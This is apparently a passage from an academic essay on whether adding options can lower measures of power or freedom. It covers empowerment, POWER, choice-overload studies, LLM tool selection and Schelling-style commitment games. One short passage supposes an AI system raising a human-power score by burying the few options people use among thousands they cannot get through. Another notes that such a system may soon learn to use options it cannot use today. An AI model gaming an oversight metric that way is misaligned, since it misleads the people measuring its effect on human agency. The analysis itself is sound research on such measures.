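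Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that the penalised score respects inclusion for all menus only if $\kappa$ is zero or negative. If $\kappa$ is positive, however small, any menu's score can be lowered by adding a bad enough option. At $\kappa=1$, a new option raises the score only if the agent would choose it more often than an even share, which for a second option means more than half the time. At lower values of $\kappa$, the required share is smaller. Adding an option worth 0 to a menu with a single option worth 1 lowers the score once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.45.

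They suggest that $\kappa$ may be positive because people worry about choosing a bad option by accident or find it burdensome to consider more options. They add that they would sometimes prefer a menu with one great choice to a menu that also had several awful ones.

### Evenly used actions

Mutual information raises the same problem, because it depends on how often the agent uses each action. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all possible frequencies, so it never falls when the agent gains actions. If we fix the frequencies instead, gaining actions can sharply reduce the score.

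Suppose an agent has two actions with different outcomes and uses them equally often. Its actions transmit $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Now add 98 copies of the first action, and keep using all the actions equally often. The second outcome then occurs only once in a hundred times, and the information falls to

$$-0.99\log 0.99-0.01\log 0.01\approx0.056\text{ nats}.$$

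Capacity stays at 0.69 because the agent could still use the odd action half the time. This adapts an example from Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), who compare the two quantities in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. They argue that a measure of what an agent's body and surroundings allow has no natural default for how often the agent uses each action, since nobody has specified a controller yet. Even equal use depends on how many names the same action has.

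Adding an action can also reduce the information when the action isn't an exact copy of an existing one. Suppose an agent in Small gains a third action that tosses a fair coin between A and B. If the agent uses all three equally, A and B still occur half the time each, but a third of the time the coin determines the outcome. The outcome's information about the action falls from 1 bit to 2/3 of a bit, even though the coin toss was already in Small's hull.

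Longer plans can have the same effect. Jung and colleagues compute both scores for a state with two actions, looking one to five steps ahead. The number of action sequences doubles with each step, reaching 32, but a growing majority lead into a dead end. If the agent uses every sequence equally often, the effective number of outcomes (the exponential of the information) falls from 2 to 1.75, 1.45, 1.26 and 1.14. If it uses the frequencies that maximize the information, the number stays at 2, because the agent always has two plans with clearly different results.

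Equal use is harmless if the formula still maximizes over something else. Ji and colleagues let an agent draw a *skill*, which is just a label, from a uniform distribution and then follow a policy that determines what to do for each label. They prove that fixing the uniform distribution loses nothing as long as we can choose the policy freely. In the 100-action example, we can assign half the labels to the odd action and half to any of the other 99, which recovers the full 0.69 nats. The guarantee no longer holds if we fix a particular policy and score the state by how much information that policy transmits.

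*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls the frozen quantity on-policy empowerment. Capacity, by contrast, depends on the state, the environment and the set of actions, whatever the agent does with them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly say of people that the maximising behaviour is a way to score the state and needn't resemble anything the person will do. Even if a person would never use their actions with the frequencies that capacity assumes, this is no objection to capacity unless we want to predict how much the person will influence what happens.

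### Scores based on what people do

Someone might still prefer to measure choices people really make, on the grounds that a choice nobody exercises isn't worth much. One way is to take the entropy of their choices. A person who goes to each of two cafés half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If a third café opens and gets 90 per cent of the visits, with the other two sharing the rest equally, the entropy is

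$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-2\times0.05\log_2 0.05\approx0.57\text{ bits}.$$

The person can still go to either of the old cafés, and presumably goes to the new one because it is better. A bad addition lowers the score with a random chooser, whereas a very good one can lower it with entropy. In this example, the entropy score falls if the new café gets more than about 77 per cent of the visits, and if it gets all of them, the person appears to have no choice.

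Entropy can still be useful for finding choices that a person might be happy to hand over. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that completes text for a human writer. The writer's next action can't carry more information about what follows than the entropy of that action. So if a language model can easily predict the next stretch of text, the writer would have little influence by typing it, and the assistant may as well fill it in. This uses entropy to choose which passages to fill in, not to score how many things the writer could have written, since a writer about to type a predictable closing line can still type anything even though the entropy of their next action is near zero.

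Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study another quantity of this kind, *goal revelation*, which is the information a person's path gives an observer about their goal. They prove that it never exceeds the information the person's actual behaviour transmits, which never exceeds empowerment. But goal revelation can fall when options are added. Suppose one café serves only coffee and another only tea, and a customer is equally likely to want either. An observer who sees only where the customer goes learns 1 bit about which drink they want. If a third café opens that serves both, and the customer always goes there, the observer learns nothing. Yet both goals are as attainable as before, and one-step empowerment has risen from 1 bit to 1.585 bits.

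Variety scores that average dissimilarities have the same weakness. Suppose the dissimilarity between a bus and a train is 1, and between a red bus and a blue one 0.1. A traveller with a blue bus and a train has an average dissimilarity of 1. Adding the red bus creates two more pairs, and the average falls to $(1+1+0.1)/3=0.7$. The largest dissimilarity stays at 1, which is consistent with inclusion. The sum also satisfies inclusion, rising to 2.1, but it counts duplicates as added variety. Adding a second, identical train instead of the red bus would raise it to 2.

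### When chance picks from the set

Some economists have defended a principle under which adding a bad option makes a set worse. It goes back to *Manipulation of social choice functions* (Gärdenfors 1976), which is about voting. Suppose a voting rule can declare several candidates tied, and a tie-break then picks one. A voter deciding whether to vote honestly has to compare sets of possible winners. Under the *Gärdenfors principle*, adding a candidate better than everyone in the set improves the set, and adding one worse than everyone in it makes the set worse.

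The second half contradicts inclusion as soon as there are two options, one better than the other. If $x$ is better than $y$, then

$$\text{Gärdenfors: }\{x\}\succ\{x,y\},\qquad\text{inclusion: }\{x,y\}\succsim\{x\}.$$

Economists often call the Gärdenfors principle "dominance", but it differs from the dominance order among states, in which adding a bad option never lowers a state's position.

Both principles are reasonable, because they concern different ways of getting a single result from a set. Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, imagine a device, possibly random, that selects one item from each set. One set ranks above another if, for every reasonable device, the person would rather have the device choose from it. If the device gives both $x$ and $y$ some chance, the expected worth of $\{x,y\}$ lies strictly between those of $x$ and $y$. When an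 item is added to a larger set, the new expected worth likewise lies between those of the old set and the added item if the old items' chances all shrink in the same proportion, as the earlier formula for averages shows.

Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, make the question of who chooses one of the main divisions of the subject. Even with two items and $x$ known to be better than $y$, they find a use for six different rankings:

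| How the result comes about | Ranking | Respects inclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance picks; person weighs the odds | $\{x\}\succ\{x,y\}\succ\{y\}$ | No |
| Chance picks; person expects the worst | $\{x\}\succ\{x,y\}\sim\{y\}$ | No |
| Chance picks; person expects the best | $\{x\}\sim\{x,y\}\succ\{y\}$ | Weakly |
| Person picks, and cares only about the result | $\{x\}\sim\{x,y\}\succ\{y\}$ | Weakly |
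| Person picks, and values freedom or flexibility too | $\{x,y\}\succ\{x\}\succ\{y\}$ | Strictly |
| Person picks, and the score measures freedom alone | $\{x,y\}\succ\{x\}\sim\{y\}$ | Strictly |
| Person gets both, and wants neither | $\{x\}\succ\{y\}\succ\{x,y\}$ | No |

The diner in Dean's example of temptation also has the ranking in the first row, where $x$ is salad and $y$ is fish, although she chooses her own lunch.

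Kannai and Peleg found that the Gärdenfors principle is hard to extend to a full ranking of sets. They add a mild requirement: if one set is strictly better than another, adding the same new item to both doesn't reverse the order. With six or more items, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies both. Number the items from 1, the best, to 6, the worst. The proof first shows that every set ties with the pair made up of its best and worst items:

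1. By the Gärdenfors principle, the best item alone beats the set without its worst item. Adding the worst item to both sides shows that the pair is at least as good as the whole set.
2. In the same way, the set without its best item beats the worst item alone. Adding the best item to both sides shows that the whole set is at least as good as the pair.

If {3} were better than {2, 5}, adding 6 to both would make {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Filling in the middle items, which changes nothing, would make {3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But item 2 is better than everything in the first set, so adding it should have improved that set. Therefore {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}, and so better than {4}. Adding 1 to {2, 5} and {4}, and filling in the middle again, makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. But the longer set differs only by item 5, which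 is worse than everything else in it and should have made it worse.

If adding the same item to two sets must preserve a strict preference between them, as in Pattanaik and Xu's axiom for counting, Barberà and colleagues show that three items are enough for a contradiction. Since {1} ranks above {1, 2}, adding 3 to both puts {1, 3} above {1, 2, 3}. But since {2, 3} ranks above {3}, adding 1 to both puts {1, 2, 3} above {1, 3}.

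Familiar scores fail one requirement or the other. Summing the items' values violates the Gärdenfors principle, because adding an item worth 1 raises a set's total even when all its other items are worth more. Averaging violates the mild requirement. A set with one item worth 7 has a higher average than a set with items worth 5 and 6 (7 versus 5.5), but adding an item worth 0 to each set reverses the order (3.5 versus about 3.67). Scoring a set by its best choice meets the mild requirement and the first half of the Gärdenfors principle, and fails only the second half, which contradicts inclusion. Kannai and Peleg note that both requirements hold for a partial ranking in which one set is at least as good as another if its best item is at least as good as the other's best and its worst item is at least as good as the other's worst.

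In a Markov decision process, outcomes depend on both choice and chance. Inclusion applies to choice, and Gärdenfors's principle applies to chance. Suppose one state always leads to A, and another has a single action that leads to A or C with equal probability, where C is always worth 0. With a uniform reward at A, POWER is 1/2 for the first state and 1/4 for the second. If futures are possible end states, the second state has the larger set but the lower score, which violates inclusion and agrees with Gärdenfors. If futures are distributions over end states, each state offers one future, and neither state's set contains the other's. A third state that let the agent choose between A and C would have a set containing both, and its POWER would be 1/2.

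## Whether the chooser can use a larger menu

Scoring a menu by its best choice credits an agent with everything it could get by always picking correctly, even when no one could find the correct pick. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader buy a winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win.

If we model the draw as happening after the sale, every ticket has the same small chance of winning, and POWER does not overstate the buyer's power. But it does overstate it when the winning number is already fixed and the buyer doesn't know it. An optimal policy is optimal for someone who knows the whole process, so it picks the winning ticket.

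### Outcomes that take one exact action

Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From a starting state, half the actions lead to a state we can call Easy and half to another we can call Haystack. In Easy, half the actions lead to one end state and half to a second. In Haystack, one action leads to a third end state, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

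An agent that starts by trying actions at random soon learns to reach both of Easy's outcomes and the common outcome of Haystack. It will almost certainly never find Haystack's other two outcomes, because even a billion tries a second since the Big Bang would total fewer than $10^{27}$.

To score such an agent, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy with a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. For $\gamma$ below 1, their *suboptimal POWER* is equivalent to

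$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\Big],$$

where $V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}$ is the value of following that policy. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER. Otherwise it can only be lower or equal. With independent uniform rewards and $\gamma$ approaching 1, the scores are:

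| What the agent knows | Start | Easy | Haystack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An optimal agent gets the best of three draws in Haystack, which beats the best of two in Easy. An agent that knows only the common action gets a single draw in Haystack, so it is better off in Easy. The first column shows that an agent can also gain power by learning, without moving.

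Easy and Haystack share no end states, so Haystack contains only a relabelled copy of Easy's futures. If Haystack's two rare actions instead led to the same two end states as Easy's actions, everything achievable in Easy would also be achievable in Haystack. The agent that doesn't know the rare actions would still score 2/3 in Easy and 1/2 in Haystack, so Suboptimal POWER violates the weak axiom.

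We can keep the axiom if we list only the futures the agent knows how to bring about. Easy then has two futures and Haystack has one that isn't among them, so the axiom doesn't rank the two states. We do the same thing when we remove from the diner's menu the dishes she lacks the willpower to choose.

### A score built on a model of human choice

Similarly, Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment score can fall if the person it models chooses worse from a larger set of actions.

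*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* works out a case in which an AI system decides how many options to offer. Each of $k$ actions leads to its own outcome, and the person wants exactly one of them. The person chooses by softmax, with a parameter $\beta$ that measures how reliably they choose. Their chance of success and their score are

$$p_k=\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta+k-1},\qquad I_k=\log_2\big(k\,p_k^{\,\zeta}\big).$$

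Adding options gives the person more goals they could attain but makes them less likely to attain each one. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of options, $k^*=(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$. Suppose $e^\beta=11$, so that the person is 11 times as likely to take the right action as any particular wrong one, and $\zeta=2$. The best number is then 10.

| Options | Chance of success | Score (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
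|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.60 | 3.32 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 1.43 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 6.64 |

Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, someone facing a hundred options scores no higher than someone with one. Heitzig and Potham regard this as an advantage because their system would avoid overwhelming people, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer them as many options as possible.

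Human error alone doesn't produce the fall in this table. At $\zeta=1$, the sum $k\,p_k$ rises towards 11 as options are added, because the new goals more than make up for the extra mistakes. But if 98 of the hundred actions serve no goal, the sum at $\zeta=1$ drops from 1.83 with two options to 0.2 with a hundred.

The layout of the options matters too. Suppose we sort the hundred options into ten folders of ten, and the person chooses a folder and then an item, with the same reliability each time. Their chance of success rises from 0.10 to $0.55^2\approx0.30$. Ignoring the short delay, their score rises from 0 to 3.19 bits, although the outcomes on offer are the same. If futures are end states, this is another violation of the weak axiom. It also suggests that an AI system could often help more by organising options than by removing them.

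For a perfect chooser, the score has a simple relation to empowerment. If $\zeta=1$ and each end state is a goal, it is the logarithm of

$$Z=\sum_s\max_a \Pr(s\mid a),$$

and it is at least as high as one-step empowerment. The smallest-ball formula for capacity gives a short proof. Take as the centre the distribution $q(s)=\max_a\Pr(s\mid a)/Z$. No action makes any outcome more than $Z$ times as likely as $q$ does, so no action's divergence from $q$ exceeds $\log_2 Z$. A ball of that radius covers every action, and capacity can't be larger than its radius.

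The bound fails for people who make mistakes. With two options and $e^\beta=11$, the score at $\zeta=1$ is 0.87 bits, below the empowerment of 1 bit. With a hundred options, the score is 3.32 bits, while empowerment, which doesn't depend on $\beta$, is 6.64 bits.

A score that includes a model of the chooser will be inaccurate if the model is wrong. If the AI system assumed $e^\beta=3$ for a person whose true value was 11, it would offer two options, leaving the person with 0.75 bits when they could have had 1.60. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" in models of human behaviour. They also suggest letting $\beta$ depend on the situation, which would reward the system for putting people in situations where they choose well.

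Whether to assume the best choice or the actual one depends on the purpose of the score. Someone watching for an AI system amassing power has reason to assume the best choice, because the system may soon learn to use options it can't use today. The resulting score may be far too high, but it won't leave out a danger merely because the system hasn't yet found the right action. Someone tracking how much power people retain has more reason to model their actual choices. Otherwise, an AI system could raise the score by burying the few options people use among thousands they would never get through.

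### When additions can't hurt a limited chooser

A score based on actual choices still respects inclusion if the agent never does worse for having more to choose from. Let $F'$ be a set of futures contained in $F$. For each goal $g$, let $\pi'_g$ be the policy the agent would choose from the smaller set and $\pi_g$ the one it would choose from the larger, and let $v_g$ measure how well a policy serves the goal. The condition is

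$$v_g(\pi_g)\ \ge\ v_g(\pi'_g)\quad\text{for every goal } g.$$

The inequality holds for each goal, so any sum over goals with fixed nonnegative weights also respects inclusion, even if we first apply an increasing function $\varphi$ to each value. Suboptimal POWER is the sum we get by weighting each goal by its probability and leaving the values unchanged. Equal weights and $\varphi(v)=v^\zeta$ give the sum in Heitzig and Potham's score, and taking the logarithm doesn't change the order.

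The condition is also necessary for suboptimal POWER to respect this inclusion under every distribution over goals, since a distribution can put all its weight on a single goal.

An agent meets the condition if it can recognise the additions and ignore them without loss. It can then carry on with $\pi'_g$, and switch only when it has found something at least as good. The agent needn't choose well. Someone who tosses a coin between A and B, and keeps doing so after C appears, scores the same as before. This is consistent with the earlier proof that only a perfect chooser satisfies inclusion for every goal and every pair of menus, because that proof also compares each menu with each of its options alone, and the coin-tosser does worse with A and B than with the better of them alone.

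Recognising added options and ignoring them without penalty are separate abilities, and losing either can harm the chooser. Suppose options have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each option examined reduces the chooser's net value by 0.01. Someone who must examine all $n$ options before taking the best gets $n/(n+1)-n/100$ on average. This peaks at 0.81 with nine options and falls just below zero with a hundred. But if they may stop after examining nine, they still average 0.81 with a hundred options, so the extra options do no harm.

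Now suppose that 91 of the hundred options are worthless and look like the other nine until examined. Examining nine at random yields about 0.24 on average, after costs. Deciding in advance to examine a different number yields at most 0.38. The person can still ignore most of the options but can't tell which ones are worthless without examining them.

Economists have modelled both kinds of chooser. Ortoleva (2008), in *The Price of Flexibility*, describes a customer choosing between phone companies that differ only in their calling plans. One offers three plans, another offers those and three more, and a third offers all six and 34 others. The customer may prefer six plans to three and also prefer six to forty. In Ortoleva's formula, the value of a menu $A$ is

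$$W(A)=\sum_s\mu(s)\max_{y\in A}u(y,s)\;-\;C(A).$$

If the weights $\mu$ are positive, the first part is Kreps's expected best choice. The second, $C(A)$, is the expected cost of thinking. In one version, this cost has one component that grows with the number of options and another that grows with how precisely people must work out their tastes to choose.

By contrast, Ortoleva notes that in a model by Ergin and Sarver, the chooser decides how much to think, and a larger menu is never worse unless something else, such as temptation, makes it so. The two models differ on whether people can ignore the extra 34 plans or feel obliged to compare them.

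### Shoppers with too many jams

Ortoleva recounts a 2000 experiment by Iyengar and Lepper which suggests that people can't always ignore extra options. A tasting booth in a Californian grocery store offered customers either 6 jams or 24. Of the customers who approached the booth, 30 per cent bought a jam when it offered 6, but only 3 per cent did when it offered 24.

Later experiments often failed to find the effect. A meta-analysis published in 2010 combined 63 results from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. On average, the experiments compared about 7 options with about 34. The mean effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. One of the experiments repeated the jam study with 504 people in Germany and found no sign of overload.

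The results behind that average varied widely, and about 68 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, looked for the causes in 99 observations covering 7,202 people. They found more overload when the decision was difficult, the options were complex, or people were unsure what they wanted or were trying to save effort. With these factors in the analysis, the overall effect of having more options was statistically significant. These findings fit the condition above, because people who are unsure of their own tastes find it harder to recognise which additions to ignore.

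McShane and Böckenholt (2017) found in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload* that the effect also depends on what the experimenters measured. Zhang and Xu (2021) argue in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* that the conflicting results are evidence of overload. If satisfaction rises with the number of options and then falls, an experiment comparing 6 options with 24 will find overload among people whose satisfaction peaks at 8, but greater satisfaction with 24 options among people whose satisfaction peaks at 30. According to their mathematical analysis and simulations, published results would be unlikely to disagree in the way they do unless such a peak exists and moves with the circumstances.

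Weak tests may have hidden some of the effect. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye argue in *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022, revised August 2026) that the usual experiments have too little statistical power. Using tests that draw on richer data about people's choices, they find strong evidence of overload in a new experiment, and they think the usual methods would probably have missed it. The average effect across all settings may well be close to zero, but it no longer seems reasonable to doubt that overload occurs in some.

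Most of these experiments measured satisfaction, regret or whether people chose anything, not what they were able to get. A shopper who buys none of 24 jams could still have bought the one they would have picked from six. The result is evidence against an actual-choice measure of power only if the shopper wanted jam and left without it.

An experiment by Salgado, also recounted by Ortoleva, comes closer to measuring the effort of choosing. People who were about to choose from 50 lotteries could have a computer replace the list with five of them, picked at random and not shown in advance. Of those offered this, 48 per cent accepted, compared with 32 per cent when the list had 25. If values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 50 would average 0.98 and the best of five 0.83. Under that assumption, anyone who accepted either thought avoiding the effort of choosing from 50 was worth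 about 0.15 or more, or doubted that they would find the best one. Telling people which lottery had been best made little difference to how many accepted, so fear of regret probably wasn't the main reason.

*Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* finds, using data from a food delivery platform, that expanding the selection attracted new customers but made purchases less frequent.

### Language models with too many tools

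A similar problem arises when large language models (LLMs) work as agents and choose among *tools*, which are programs they can call to do things like search a database or book a meeting. A developer can count the tools and check whether the agent picked the right one, so the evidence bears more directly on what the chooser achieves.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tests a system that decides how many tools to show for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, picked the right tool 93.1 per cent of the time with the system's lists, which were mostly shorter than five tools, and 87.1 per cent of the time when it always saw five. On requests of medium difficulty, where the right tool was on the list but not at the top, the figures were 76.8 and 60.9 per cent, so even five tools were enough to cause mistakes.

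A shorter list can leave out the tool the agent needs. In a collection of 3,251 tools, always showing five included the right tool for 64.7 per cent of requests, compared with 61.9 per cent for the adaptive system. But on hard requests, where the search ranked the right tool between sixth and twentieth, a list of five always missed it, while the adaptive system went further down the ranking and included it 16.7 per cent of the time. In a smaller collection of 370 tools, the adaptive system showed seven on average and included the right one for 90.3 per cent of requests, compared with 90.8 per cent for a list of 50.

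*The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that models were 10 to 16 percentage points less accurate when given 100 retrieved items than when given 10, although the longer list almost always contained something relevant. The longer list also cost ten times as much to process. The paper applies the result to tools and cites a case in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) before the agent received a request.

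*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds the same decline across several tasks and model families, with up to 640 options, though the size of the decline varies. Asking the model to reason step by step, criticise its own answer or compare options in pairs sometimes raised accuracy but didn't stop the decline. The reasoning tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so they may be a poor guide to how well the strongest current models would perform.

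These experiments show that the condition for inclusion fails for some goals, but a score that averages over goals can still rise. Suppose new tools lower an agent's success rate on its old tasks from 93 to 87 per cent, but also let it succeed 87 per cent of the time on tasks it could not do before. Its average success rate rises if the new tasks make up more than about 6 per cent of all tasks. An agent that picks the wrong tool can also often try another if it notices the mistake.

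The harm from adding an option depends heavily on how closely it resembles the existing ones. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) studies agents that choose from a library of skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work). It finds that accuracy falls once the library exceeds a certain size, mainly because some skills are easy to confuse. A near-duplicate that does the same job slightly worse is therefore one of the riskiest additions, even though it lets the agent achieve almost nothing new.

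## Whether other agents react to the added option

Gaining an option may harm even someone who always chooses well and can ignore extra options without effort, if other people behave differently because the option exists. Suppose two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time, and each knows the other's options and preferences. Row can only play Up. Column can play Left, which gives both players 2, or Right, which gives Row 0 and Column 1. Column plays Left, so Row gets 2.

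Now Row gains a second option, Down. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Down is better for Row whatever Column does, so Column expects Row to play Down. Column then gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so Column plays Right, and Row ends up with 1 instead of 2. This pair of choices is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Row would like to promise to stick to Up, but Column has no reason to believe the promise. A customer can have the same problem if they gain the right to renegotiate the price of a custom part after it is built, because the supplier may refuse to build it.

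### What Row can guarantee

Row's *guaranteed* payoff, or max-min value, is the most Row can be sure of getting whatever Column does. With only Up, it is 0, because Column might play Right. Adding Down raises it to 1 but lowers Row's actual payoff from 2 to 1.

The guarantee can never fall when Row gains options. Let $A$ be Row's set of options, $B$ Column's, and $u(a,b)$ Row's payoff. The guarantee is

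$$g(A)=\max_{a\in A}\ \min_{b\in B}\ u(a,b).$$

The inner minimum is the worst that can happen if Row picks $a$. It depends on $a$ and $B$, not on Row's other options. Enlarging $A$ to $A'$ therefore leaves the worst case for each old option unchanged, and the maximum is taken over a larger set, so $g(A)\le g(A')$. If Row can randomise, the same argument applies, because Row can still use any old mixture by giving the new options zero probability. It also applies to longer games if we treat each complete plan as one option.

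The equilibrium payoff has no such protection. If $b(A)$ is what Column does on seeing that Row's options are $A$, Row gets

$$e(A)=\max_{a\in A}\ u\big(a,\,b(A)\big),$$

and enlarging $A$ can change $b(A)$. Inclusion holds again if Column reacts to what Row does instead of what Row could do. Suppose Row moves first and Column sees the move. Row then plays Up, Column replies with Left, and Row gets 2, as before. Row does even better by visibly handing the decision to a machine that plays Down 49 per cent of the time. Column still slightly prefers Left, which now averages 1.02 against 1, and Row averages 2.49.

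| Row's payoff | Up only | Up and Down |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 0 | 1 |
| Both choose at once | 2 | 1 |
| Both choose at once, but Column doesn't know about Down | 2 | 3 |
| Row moves first and Column sees it | 2 | 2 |
| Row visibly commits to odds | 2 | almost 2.5 |

Down lowers Row's payoff only when Column knows about it and Row can't commit to leaving it alone.

### Freedom before and after we know what others want

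Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, distinguishes two ways to judge a person's freedom when outcomes also depend on other people. *Ex ante* freedom depends on everyone's options but ignores the others' preferences. *Ex post* freedom takes those preferences into account, for example by considering only equilibria. Bervoets studies *ex ante* freedom and characterises two ways of comparing situations. One uses the best outcome the person could reach, which rises from 2 to 3 when Row gains Down. The other uses the guarantee, which rises from 0 to 1.

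Bervoets argues that a change in the neighbours' preferences should not change how free someone is. Ex post freedom does not meet this requirement. If Column came to value the outcome of Down and Left at 2 instead of 0, Column would play Left and Row would get 3, although nobody's options had changed. This is a good reason to exclude equilibrium payoffs from a measure of power, unless the measure is meant to predict how people will fare.

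The proof for guarantees assumes that Column's options stay the same. Although giving Row more options can raise Row's guarantee, giving other people more options can lower it. In Bervoets's example, someone walks in a forest every weekend, and then a new law lets the neighbours hunt there. The walker can still go, but might now get shot, so the worst case is worse.

Adding to other people's options can also help a person. Bervoets imagines a country that allows doctors to use only traditional treatments, and then lets them use modern ones too. Patients may live longer, and the best outcome they could reach improves. But the outcome they can guarantee themselves stays the same, because a doctor could still withhold the modern treatment. A measure based only on guarantees therefore omits every benefit that depends on someone else's cooperation, which is a large gap in an account of what people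 can do.

### Schelling on binding oneself

Since Row loses by having Down, Row would gain by visibly getting rid of it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, built a theory of negotiation on moves of this kind. For example, a buyer values a house at \$20,000 and would like to pay \$16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would go higher. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit \$5,000 if they pay more than \$16,000. At \$17,000, the buyer would now gain \$3,000 on the house but lose \$5,000 on the bet, so the seller can only accept \$16,000 or lose the sale.

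The trick fails if the seller doesn't know about it, has made a similar commitment to \$19,000 (in which case there is no sale), or pays the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Real negotiators use less artificial versions. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before wage talks so that management can see that the officials couldn't accept a lower offer. According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether people can make firm commitments.

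Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a commitment as a visible and irreversible cut to some of one's own payoffs. In one of the book's games, Column moves first and Row replies. With the options renamed, the payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Row would answer Left with Up and Right with Down. Column prefers the outcome of Left and Up, so Column plays Left and Row gets 2. If Row first attaches a penalty of 5 to playing Up, Row will play Down whatever Column does, so Column switches to Right and Row gets 5 without incurring the penalty. Row has gained influence over Column but lost security, because Column could still play Left out of spite or by mistake, which lowers Row's guaranteed payoff from 2 to 0.

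Schelling thinks the phrase "bargaining power" is misleading if it suggests that money, strength or intelligence always helps a negotiator. In his theory, the power to constrain an opponent can depend on the power to bind oneself. This is power *over* someone, close to Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, recalled by Oberman, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. An agent can have more of this power with fewer options, so it doesn't satisfy the inclusion axiom. The guarantee measures power *to* secure an outcome, and it does satisfy the axiom.

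A defender of inclusion might reply that being able to bind oneself is also an option. A buyer who can make the bet starts with a larger menu than one who can't, and does better with it. That is true of this buyer, but the ability to make commitments can also attract pressure. As Schelling points out, a secret ballot stops voters from proving how they voted. This hinders anyone who wants to sell a vote, but it protects other voters, because threatening someone who can't prove they complied is pointless. If voters regained the option of proving their vote, they could be worse off, even though each could decline to use it if no one threatened them.

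An agent can sometimes benefit from giving others an option they can use against it. Schelling notes that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. This right lets a company make believable promises, and few people would lend it money or sign a contract with it otherwise.

### Dworkin on pressure and responsibility

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin extended the argument beyond negotiation in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982). According to a teacher's notes from Pomona College, he rejected the assumption that having an additional option can't make anyone worse off, since nobody has to take it.

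Dworkin's objection applies even when people choose well. *Against the Right to Die*, an essay that builds on Schelling and Dworkin, uses the case of a night cashier who would rather not be able to open the shop's safe. The cashier would know exactly when to open it, and robbers would know that too. Suppose that the cashier loses 1 by opening the safe in a robbery, and that a robber who doesn't get the money does harm worth 10. A cashier without the combination is no use to a robber and loses nothing, but one who has it attracts a robber, sensibly opens the safe, and loses 1.

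Knowing the combination makes a robbery more likely, but it raises the cashier's guarantee, as the added option raised Row's. If a robber turned up either way, the cashier would lose only 1 with the combination and 10 without it.

This case therefore gives us no reason to say that the combination reduces the cashier's power, since the robber comes because of what the cashier can do. Dworkin asks whether more choice is *better*, and someone can answer no while accepting inclusion as a requirement on power. Likewise, Row can secure more with Down available and still regret having it.

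A new option can also make people responsible for something that used to just happen. *Against the Right to Die* gives the example of a dinner invitation. Without one, the guest is absent without having done anything. Once invited, the guest can attend, but can be absent only by refusing. Someone may prefer attending to refusing and still wish the invitation had never come. The essay argues that offering assisted dying could similarly burden some patients who want to live, because others may then expect them to justify staying alive. It assumes that patients never choose wrongly, so the harm it describes doesn't come from mistakes.

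Whether the invitation violates the inclusion axiom depends on how we describe futures. If we describe a future only by where the guest spends the evening, the invitation adds one future and removes none. If we also include whether the guest refused an invitation, it adds two futures and removes one, so neither the old set nor the new one contains the other. We sometimes need the finer description even if we care only about what the person can do later. The essay compares the option of dying to a right to duel in a society obsessed with honour. A man who declines a legal duel may lose the respect of people he needs to work with, which wouldn't happen if nobody could duel. He has then lost the future in which he avoids the fight and keeps his standing, so he has lost some of his power.

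These cases count against particular options, not against having many. *Do We Have Too Much Choice* rejects the view that additional choice stops being valuable once people have enough, and argues that psychological evidence and social trends, if anything, support optimism about additional choice.

### An adviser who can only talk

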